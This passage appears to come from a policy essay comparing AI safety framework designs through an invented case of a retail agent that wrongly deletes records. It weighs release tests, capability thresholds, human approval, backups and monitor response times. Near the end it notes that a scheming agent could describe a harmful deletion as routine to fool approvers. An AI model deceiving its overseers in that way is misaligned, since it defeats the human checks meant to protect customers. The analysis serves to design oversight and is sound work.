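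A narrow scheme can also reassure people too much, because a manager who reads that a model is below every threshold may not ask which failures the thresholds cover. Better labelling would help. The gap between teams is harder to fix and probably needs one person who sees both sets of results and can stop the release.

Tracking more abilities seems the weakest of the three designs for catching careless errors. Carelessness is often a lack of ability, so a model may become less likely to delete the wrong file as it improves. A weaker model could make more mistakes while staying below every ability threshold. The design works better for persistence, although almost every useful agent would soon pass a persistence threshold.

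### An agent with write access

A model that fails the stealth tests might work as an agent for retailers, with write access to their live systems so that it can correct stock records and remove old ones. If it deletes records that a shop still needs in 1 of every 10,000 jobs, and its customers run 50,000 jobs a week, it will make about five wrong deletions a week. These numbers are invented.

If the developer keeps its deception scheme narrow and adds a release test, the scheme will clear the model, so only the test can catch the fault. If the fault causes a wrong deletion in 1 of 10,000 jobs, a test with 3,000 realistic deletion jobs has about a 26% chance of showing at least one (1 − 0.9999^3,000). The developer will probably see none and release the model. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 30,000 jobs. The test is still worth having because it would almost certainly catch a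 fault that occurred in 1 of 100 jobs, but it doesn't protect the retailers from the rarer one.

Suppose instead that the developer adds working unaided for long periods to its list of tracked abilities. The agent now triggers an assessment. If the assessors test for dishonesty or sabotage, the agent passes, because it engages in neither. If they run more deletion jobs, they are repeating the release test on a larger scale. A simpler agent that can't work unaided for long wouldn't trigger the assessment, even if it deleted records more often.

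Under the third design, write access to live systems triggers the precautions. The agent can change only the tables it needs, a person approves each deletion, and the retailer keeps backups. Suppose that the people giving approval stop 80% of the wrong deletions, since they get used to clicking "yes", and that backups restore 99% of the rest. The expected number of permanent losses is then:

5 × 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.01 a week

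That's about one permanent loss every two years across all customers, compared with five wrong deletions a week before. Nobody had to know beforehand what triggers the mistake. But this estimate holds only if the two protections fail independently. If the agent can also write to the backups, one bad command might delete both the records and their copies. In the worst case, the backups would give no protection, and there would be about one permanent loss a week.

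Monitoring gives limited protection. When a monitor surfaces a problem in OpenAI's research systems, the company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they pause the activity. Because a deletion takes seconds, a monitor that works at this speed can stop an agent from repeating the mistake but can't prevent the first loss.

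This design is burdensome because it also applies to agents that would never make the mistake. It is also hard for the developer to enforce, since a retailer can connect the model to its database through its own software. The developer can make approval the default in its own products and limit deletion in its contracts, but it may not know what access the model has, and that access can change long after the safety review.

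Even so, the third design does best in this example, and a release test reduces the work it requires by removing the common faults first. The deception test is still useful because a person who approves deletions relies on the agent's description of what it wants to delete, and a skilled schemer could describe a harmful deletion as routine. A low stealth score makes that less likely, though an honest agent can still describe the wrong folder by mistake.
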